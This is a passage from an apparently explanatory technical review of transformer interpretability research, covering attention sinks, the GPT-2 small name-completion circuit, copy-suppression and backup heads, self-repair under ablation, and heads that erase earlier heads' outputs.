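| Second token relevant, sink at first token | 5, 10, 0 | 0.007, 0.993, 0.000 | (2.98, 0.99) | 3.14 |

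Without a sink, the head adds a blend of irrelevant tokens. A score of 5 for the first token shrinks that output to about a fifteenth of its length. The head can still fetch a relevant token, because a score of 10 easily outweighs the sink's 5.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head they found in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special marker that begins the text. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

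A short value vector is a requirement for any sink that works as a no-op, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved. Suppose a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

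The other tokens share too little weight to cancel a long vector at the sink. In the second row of the table, the formula limits the length to just under 0.2, and the actual length is 0.1.

The best evidence for the no-op account comes from models of about 60 million parameters that Gu and colleagues trained. In the standard version, 18 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token. In another version, each head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token and whose value was fixed at zero. The first-token sinks disappeared, 73 per cent of heads attended heavily to the extra key instead, and the models predicted text as well as the standard version did. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero value with a fixed vector of large magnitude, heads stopped attending heavily to the extra key, and 26 per cent of them had a sink at the first token again. One would expect this if heads need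 somewhere to put their attention and training selects whichever place adds least to the residual stream.

Fewer than 1 per cent of heads had a sink in models that used a sigmoid function, which computes each attention weight separately, so the weights did not have to sum to one. Making the sigmoid weights sum to one brought sinks back in 30 per cent of heads. In models with one billion parameters, replacing softmax with separate sigmoid weights cut the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 per cent and made predictions only slightly worse.

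A smaller experiment varied the training objective. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with about one million parameters to find a value hidden among filler tokens. The first token received 31.6 per cent of attention when training scored a prediction at every position, but only 4.9 per cent when it scored just the final answer. This fits the no-op account, since training doesn't penalise a head's harmful output at positions that aren't scored. However, in one of the three runs scored at every position, the figure was only 8.9 per cent. Both versions had also barely learned the task, answering 32 to 33 per cent of questions correctly when picking any value present in the text would score 25 per cent.

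### The sink circuit in GPT-2 small

The no-op account explains why a sink is useful but not how the model makes every head prefer the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues worked this out for GPT-2 small. Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors at two positions, as the head receives them, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ (before the division by $\sqrt{d}$) is

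$$(x_i W_Q) \cdot (x_j W_K) + b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K) + \text{terms that are the same for every } j.$$

Softmax ignores the last terms because only differences between scores matter. The first term depends on both tokens. The second depends only on the token that receives attention, so it raises or lowers that token's score for every query alike. In most heads of the later layers, this second term is far larger at the first position than anywhere else. The reason goes back to the start of the model:

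1. The first layer's MLP turns the positional encoding of position one (the learned vector that marks the position) into a vector with three enormous entries out of 768, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Researchers call such values massive activations.
2. The residual stream carries these entries to the later layers.
3. The key matrices there respond strongly to the same three entries. The key they produce from the first position's signal points in a similar direction to the query bias, while the corresponding keys for other positions tend to point away from it.

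To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues took 300 texts (100 film-review sentences, 100 maths problems and 100 pieces of code) and cut each to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh layers. They repeated this under ten conditions, including the unaltered model.

| Condition | Mean attention to position one |
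|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first positional encoding with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed encodings of positions one and two | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw encodings at the same point instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all positional encodings | 0.099 |
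| Stop the key matrices reading the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Stop them reading three random entries | 0.563 |

Zeroing the first token's embedding had almost no effect, so the sink doesn't depend on which word comes first. Replacing the token's positional encoding reduced attention to half of an even share, which is about 0.034 for these texts. The two swaps show that the later layers respond to the positional encoding after the first MLP has processed it. The random-entry control shows that damaging the key matrices doesn't always weaken the sink.

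The MLP result is harder to interpret. Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the MLPs from every layer, which damages the model in many ways at once, so the drop to 0.283 is weak evidence about the first MLP. Swapping the processed encodings tests the same claim more cleanly.

The account is also incomplete. Without the query bias, the first position still received about seven times an even share of attention, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not identify them, and they studied only the finished model, not how the circuit develops in training.

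### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that at least one kind of task requires sinks, so a better training method would not avoid them there. Each input is a start token followed by tokens that contain random numbers, and one of these tokens is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. Similarly, the apostrophe head in Gemma fetches something under one condition and does nothing otherwise.

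The theorem for a single softmax attention layer is as follows. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$ also satisfies

$$a_{i1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. In other words, as the model's error approaches zero, its attention to the start token approaches 100 per cent wherever it has to output nothing.

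The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer gives some attention weight to ordinary tokens when it should output zero. Their contents are random, so the output can stay at zero only if the value matrix erases them. But the same matrix must preserve those contents at the trigger, where the layer has to compute their average. The start token has no contents to preserve, so the layer can give it a value of zero.

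ReLU attention avoids the problem because it does not force the weights to sum to one. It replaces negative scores with zero, so a head can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly without attending to the start token at non-trigger positions. As predicted, the trained softmax model gave the start token nearly all its attention at these positions on 1,000 test inputs, while the trained ReLU model gave it almost none and was about as accurate.

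The theorem assumes that the model consists only of attention, that the start token and the trigger each have a dedicated marker, and that the numbers in the other tokens come from a continuous distribution. Real language models don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. One head in a trained four-layer model had no sink. The theorem therefore explains why some sinks are unavoidable in a model with heads like the apostrophe head, but not why more than half of GPT-2's attention goes to one position.

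### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks benefit the network as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring paints until only one colour is left. A sink slows the mixing by drawing attention weight to the first position and away from other tokens.

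The effect multiplies across layers. One token can influence another along many routes, and the strength of a route depends on the product of the attention weights along it. A route through three layers with a weight of 0.2 in each has a product of 0.008. If a sink reduces each weight to 0.02, the product falls to 0.000008.

Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can also make a model much worse at predicting text. In a 120-million-parameter model they had trained with the marker always in first place, removing it increased the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the experiment compares a working model with one that can no longer predict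 text well.

They also tested the predictions that sinks should be stronger in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. Models of about 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many more when trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the start marker at least 80 per cent of their attention, compared with 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Using the looser 30 per cent threshold, Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size only in Pythia, one of the five model families they compared.

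The result on text length doesn't favour the brake account over the no-op account, because a head also has to learn a stronger sink to do nothing in a long text. In the three-token example, a score of 5 gave the sink 99 per cent of the weight. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens instead of two, the same score would give it only 13 per cent. The two accounts are also compatible, since a head that adds nothing to the stream mixes nothing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op.

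### A place to store information

In the third account, a model uses sinks to collect information and pass it on. This can't be right as stated for the first token of a GPT-style model, because the first position receives no information about the rest of the text. That position could supply at most a constant vector or information about the first token itself.

Later sinks don't have this limitation. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such a sink labels the tokens that attend to it. In Phi-3 Medium, they found a head with two sinks. The tokens that attended to each sink received a shared component specific to that sink, and the two groups were still distinguishable many layers later. They also proved that a two-layer model can use such labels to average the numbers after a separator. The separator becomes a sink and labels every number after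 it, and the second layer averages only the labelled numbers.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that Phi-3 uses the labels is indirect. They removed half of the model's parameters with several compression methods, and the methods that destroyed some sinks also left the model less able to benefit from worked examples in a prompt. But compression changes much more than the sinks. They themselves think that earlier accounts, such as the no-op, correctly describe the first token.

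Image models provide better causal evidence because their attention runs in both directions, so any position can collect information from the whole image. In one such model, DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. One group had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Setting these vectors to zero changed little, but replacing them with ordinary ones disrupted the model. The other group had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them, and the model was sensitive to the removal of this contribution. A single network can therefore contain both no-op sinks and sinks that pass something on.

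The null-position and storage accounts predict the same attention weights, but value vectors can be used to distinguish them, contrary to Rizwan and colleagues' claim that the two predict the same measurable signature. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens. The null-position account therefore has the strongest support for the first token in language models.

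### Other architectures build sinks from other parts

GPT-2's sink depends on a query bias, an MLP and a positional encoding, but models that lack one of these can still form sinks. Many models without query biases have strong sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work that found sinks in transformers without MLPs. Gu and colleagues trained a model without positional encodings, and 20 per cent of its heads had a sink, about the same as in their standard model.

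A model without positional encodings can still recognise the first token, because it is the only one with no earlier tokens to attend to. Its attention output is its own value, while every other token gets an average of several tokens' values. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that this averaging reduces the variance of later tokens' vectors, and that a few MLP neurons greatly amplify the difference. They created sinks at positions of their choice, both by changing which tokens could attend to which and by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector.

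When the input was one token repeated, the share of heads with an attention sink fell to zero in Mistral and Llama models but was still 62 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Mistral and Llama models add no positional encodings to the residual stream, so every position has the same vector and none stands out. GPT-2 XL adds a different encoding at each position, so the vectors differ.

Massive activations are also unnecessary. The models that Gu and colleagues trained with an extra key had none, even though their heads still gave that key most of their attention. Large entries in the residual stream are one way to make a token's key stand out, and a model with a dedicated key doesn't need them.

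A change that removes the sink in one model may therefore do nothing in another. Most Llama models, for example, have no query bias to delete. Even the extra key does not always work as well as it did for Gu and colleagues. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a similar learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Giving heads a direct way to output nothing has worked better at scale. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which a learned gate on each head's output cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent.

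Softmax may not fully explain sinks either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token also dominates in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is based on Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention. Ran-Milo, however, describes Mamba-based models as free of sinks. Mamba has no attention weights to read directly, so the 2026 result depends on how one reconstructs them from the model's internal calculations.

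### Reading attention maps

An attention map shows the weight that each token gives to every earlier one, and a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. A bright cell can add little to the stream. In the second row of the three-token example, the first token gets 99 per cent of the weight, yet the head adds almost nothing. Multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector gives a better measure of importance, although it does not show whether later layers use the result.

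A stripe of attention over a full stop is more ambiguous than one over the first token, because a full stop can hold the content of its sentence as well as serve as a sink. A later section describes a model that uses a sink as a threshold.

Sinks also complicate ablation. Zeroing only a no-op sink's value vector should do little harm, because the vector is already close to zero. Zeroing the whole residual stream at that position also erases the key, so heads that relied on the sink spread their attention over other tokens and add unwanted information to the stream. The zeroing experiments on full stops may have caused this kind of disruption.

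## A head that suppresses copied words, and heads that take over when others are removed

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model may behave differently once a component is removed. The best-studied example is the name-completion task, in which GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Most of them do roughly what a programmer might expect, but two heads lower the score of the correct name. Another eight do little until a researcher removes the heads that normally supply the answer, after which they supply it themselves.

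### Finding the name by elimination

A simple method for this task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small does something similar:

1. At the second "John", several heads (including the induction heads mentioned earlier) attend to the first "John" or to the token just after it. They write a signal that this name has occurred before.
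2. At the last token, "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. What they add to the stream changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. Three "name-mover" heads attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to. They multiplied the vectors for many names by these heads' value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

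The signal in step 2 could identify which name or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from sentences with different names or name positions. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the correct name and the other one.

| Name in the signal | Position of "John" in the signal | Position of "Mary" in the signal |
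|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 (unaltered) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

GPT-2 small rules out an answer mostly by its position in the sentence rather than by the name itself. Wang and colleagues found that position contributes about 2.3 to the logit difference and the name about 1.0. Changing the position always reversed the answer, while changing only the name never did.

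### How much the circuit explains

In the full model, the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average than the other name's. When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the difference was still about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the original. The MLPs kept running normally, and the model could not do the task without them, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' contribution.

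Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both got worse by the same amount. Both did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

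Knowing the circuit helped the researchers predict errors. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", it should make more errors when "Mary" is repeated too. They tested this by adding a middle sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the standard ones. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The rule "cross out repeated names" also does not explain why the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts that repeated "Mary".

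All of these figures compare only two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, instead checked whether the first word that GPT-2 small generated was the correct name. The model got it right in 79.7 per cent of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gave somebody "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 that used one of the other seven objects, such as a book or a drink.

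The internal feature that best distinguished failures from successes seemed to represent cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two senses of the word. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated four more sets of prompts, the "keys" prompts still failed at least 75 per cent of the time, but a different feature best distinguished failures from successes each time they looked beyond the original set. The cause remains unknown. Their scoring counts any word other than the correct name as a failure, so a model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail without having mixed up the two people. The result is compatible with the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported, but it shows that a circuit for choosing between two names need not explain when the model produces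 a name at all.

### Copy suppression

The two heads that lower the correct name's score are L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since confident wrong predictions incur a high loss in training.

Someone who saw only the name-completion task might conclude that L10H7 is a head for getting names wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text and found a more general rule. Their example is "All's fair in love and":

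1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. Here they raise the logit of "love", which would give "All's fair in love and love".
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The same steps explain the name-completion result. The name movers raise the score for "Mary", which is the correct answer in this case. L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that score, but not by enough to change the model's answer. In a sample of web-text predictions drawn from the 5 per cent that L10H7 improved most, 80 per cent met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression.

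They also found the rule in the head's parameters, without running the model on any text. Let $E$ contain a vector for every vocabulary token (its embedding after the first MLP), let $W_U$ be the unembedding, and let $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ combine the head's value and output matrices and its query and key matrices. Two products then describe the head's behaviour in an idealised setting:

$$W_U W_{OV} E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U W_{QK} E.$$

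Each column of the first matrix shows how attending to one token changes the logits of all tokens. If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries, which show each token's effect on its own logit, should be strongly negative. For 84.70 per cent of vocabulary tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

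Each row of the second matrix shows how strongly the head attends to every possible earlier token when the model predicts a particular token. If the head attends most to earlier copies of the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, and it was in 95.72 per cent of rows. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that attended to copies of the *current* token might produce a similar result. The researchers tested this by using the current token's vector in place of the predicted token's, and the pattern was much weaker.

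Real inputs are messier than these because a stream vector contains much more than one prediction. When L10H7 attended substantially to a token in web text, that token was still among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases. The most suppressed token was often a close variant of the attended one. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison".

### What the 76.9 per cent figure means

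McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of L10H7's effect. They calculated this by stripping the head down to copy suppression and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They kept only the part of each output that lowered the attended token's own logit, and replaced the outputs from all other tokens with averages.

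They measured the change in predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $D_{\text{stripped}}$ is the average divergence from the unaltered model when the stripped-down head is running, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced with its average, then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 0.769.$$

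The main gap is that the stripped-down head still uses the original attention weights, so the test doesn't examine what determines how strongly the head attends to each token. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses. When they recomputed the attention using only the predictions present in the stream, they recovered 25 per cent of the effect. They reached 61 per cent after including closely related words and fitting two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary.

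The figure also depends on the measure, falling to 45 per cent with the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) instead of KL divergence. The score is not specific to copy suppression, since ablations of this kind preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest. Copy suppression is clearly L10H7's main function, but the 76.9 per cent score does not measure how much of the head is understood.

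It is also unclear why training produces such a head. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may correct crude copying by earlier layers or make the model less overconfident, as some neurons covered later do. Another possibility is that it compensates for GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

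### Heads that take over

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. The negative heads now reduced the model's preference for the correct name by less, and L10H7 even increased it. Several other heads also contributed much more to the answer. The researchers selected eight of these and called them backup name movers.

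Four of the eight heads behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend more to one of the occurrences of "John". Wang and colleagues say their cutoff for including a head was arbitrary.

In their punctuation tests, Chauhan and colleagues guarded against this compensation by later components, which is called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total increase in these contributions.

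When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes favour the correct answer.

Researchers understand the backup heads less well. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" and passed the rest on to the backup heads. Most of them barely changed their behaviour, so something in the rest of the output must suppress them, rather than the already high logit of "Mary". Researchers do not yet know what that part of the output contains.

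### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a copying head adds 2.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". In model A, a suppressor cancels 70 per cent of whatever the copier adds. In model B, a backup head adds 1.4, but only when the copier isn't working. The other components contribute 2.0 in model A and 0.6 in model B, so both models start with a logit difference of 2.6.

| Intervention | Model A (suppressor) | Model B (backup) |
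|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 − 1.4 + 2.0 = 2.6 | 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| Remove the copier | 0 − 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 | 0 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 |
| Remove the copier, freeze the other head's output | 0 − 1.4 + 2.0 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Remove only the other head | 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| Remove both heads | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Removing the copier costs only 0.6 in either model, although it was contributing 2.0. In model A, this is because the suppressor falls silent too: with nothing to suppress, its −1.4 disappears. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. Applied to the logit difference here, that is

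$$-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4.$$

The copier writes 2.0 into the output, but the model loses only 0.6 without it. Both numbers are correct measures of the head's importance. A researcher who ranked heads by the size of their ablation effects would put the suppressor in model A (1.4) above the copier (0.6), and would miss the backup in model B entirely. Removing the two heads together distinguishes the models. Once the copier is gone, removing the suppressor makes no further difference, but the model with the backup loses another 1.4 when that head is removed too.

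### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this takeover effect to search for backup heads. They removed the known main heads first, then measured how much each remaining head's ablation effect had grown. For GPT-2 small's name movers, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary single-head ablation and 50 per cent for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure averaged 40 per cent, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disruption.

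On their prompts, removing the name movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs while removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good causal evidence that the backups compensate for part of the loss.

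The method requires knowing which main heads to remove. It also appears to work less well beyond this circuit. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on different sets of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12 (1 would be perfect).

### A switch or a steady counterweight?

The backup heads' initial contribution of 0.57 means that they were already helping in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. Both findings count against the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that these heads switch on when they detect a failure.

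Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea of a switch by weakening the name movers gradually. They took two of them, L9H6 and L9H9, and moved their outputs step by step toward the values from a sentence with the two names exchanged. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for the original output, 0 for the midpoint, which favours neither name, and −1 for the exchanged sentence. They modelled the contribution of a later head $r$ as

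$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

In seven of the ten later heads tested, the head's contribution changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, always with a negative slope. The slope was −0.89 for L10H7 and between −0.02 and −0.13 for the other six. If these heads worked like switches, their contributions would have stayed constant until $\lambda$ fell below some threshold.

L11H10 looked like an exception because its response was curved. The curve arose because L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. Once L10H7 has suppressed a name, L11H10 has less left to suppress. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost four times as steep.

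Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens when heads that were already opposing the answer oppose it less. This describes L10H7 well but is less convincing for the backup heads, because a negative slope only means that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less. A head that helps a little in the intact model and a lot after ablation would also have a negative slope, even if it never opposed the answer. The researchers also note that they can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves with their data. The experiment is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not show that backups and suppressors are the same kind of head.

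### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, and in their examples a later attention layer increased its contribution to the original answer. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2.

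Those experiments used factual prompts and disabled whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

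Part of this repair does not involve any other head or neuron. Removing a head's output usually makes the final residual stream shorter, and LayerNorm then scales up everything that remains. For a head with no components after it except the final LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the LayerNorm scaling factors before and after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scaling factor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by

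$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21.$$

A 2 per cent change in LayerNorm's scale hides more than half of the loss from removing a head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication because the measurements are noisy. Some neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output also contribute to self-repair, because they cancel less when the head is removed.

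All of this could happen even if training never prepared the model for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can often do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names, which supports this explanation. But they note that induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't apply to every head.

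Many newer models also show partial cancellation without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 did not show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so its suppression heads are not simply an instance of it.

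### What ablation can still measure

Ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Because repair is mostly incomplete, the largest effects should remain visible. Errors are more likely for borderline components and where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers.

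Precise comparisons between components are less reliable. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the answer and by the damage from ablating it. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers. The direct effect was also usually larger, although one would expect ablation to do at least as much damage, since it also removes information that later layers use.

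Suppressors cause a different problem when researchers judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's score. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the negative heads or the backups, and it matched the intact model about as well as their full circuit did. A circuit can therefore match the model well and still lack heads that affect the answer.

The choice of replacement value matters too. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, because this can change the LayerNorm scale a lot, and suggest freezing that scale during the experiment. Replacing the output with its average, called mean ablation, can affect heads unevenly. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how far mean ablation moves each name mover relative to the normal difference between a sentence and its name-swapped partner. It pushed L9H6 outside the range between the two normal values for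 40 per cent of sentence pairs, compared with 8 per cent for L9H9. Mean ablation can therefore be a much harsher test of one head than of another, even when both do the same job.

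## Heads that erase what an earlier head wrote

Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a word that earlier components have predicted. In a four-layer model, six heads cancel most of what one first-layer head has added to the residual stream, whatever the text is about. Nobody could infer this cancellation from the model's predictions, and because of it, direct logit attribution can credit the first-layer head with an effect that later heads have mostly removed.

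### Why a model might need to erase

Components can only add to the residual stream, so a vector written in the first layer stays in the sum through the last layer unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore compared the stream's dimensions to memory and expected them to be in high demand. An MLP typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier MLPs together have 100 neurons per dimension, and so do the 25 later ones.

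A stream 512 numbers wide has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model can use more directions if they overlap slightly, but a component that reads one then picks up a little of the others as noise. Content that no later component needs would add to that noise.

Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some components do "memory management" by reading a vector and writing its negative to delete it. They found hints of this in the parameters. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads that attended mainly to the current token had value and output matrices that reversed part of what they read. They added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case they would be part of a specific computation rather than general cleanup.

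### Measuring how much of a vector is left

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, defined erasure as three steps:

1. A writing component adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Later components read this output and use it.
3. An erasing component reads it too and writes a negative version, which removes it.

To follow a vector $b$ through the model, they used the projection ratio

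$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which gives the proportion of $b$ present in another vector $a$. If $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present and 0 means that none of it is left. If $a$ is a later component's output, a negative ratio means that the component writes against $b$.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions, where the writer's output is $b = (2, 1)$ and so $\|b\|^2 = 5$.

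| Vector $a$ | Value | $a \cdot b$ | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the writer | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Stream after the writer | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Eraser's output | (−2.3, 0.1) | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Stream after the eraser | (−1.3, 3.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The eraser's output is the sum of (−1.8, −0.9), which removes 90 per cent of $b$, and (−0.5, 1), which is at right angles to $b$ and has some other effect. The ratio measures only the first part. A ratio near zero means that the original vector is gone, but an earlier component may already have copied the information in $b$ to another direction, which the ratio would not detect.

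### Six heads against one

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The model has a 512-dimensional residual stream and four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with eight heads each. They ran it on 300 samples of its training data and tracked the output of every head and MLP.

The clearest case was L0H2, a head in layer 0, the first layer. The median projection ratio of the residual stream onto L0H2's output rose to about 1 when the head wrote and stayed there through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads consistently produced outputs that opposed L0H2's, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of it.

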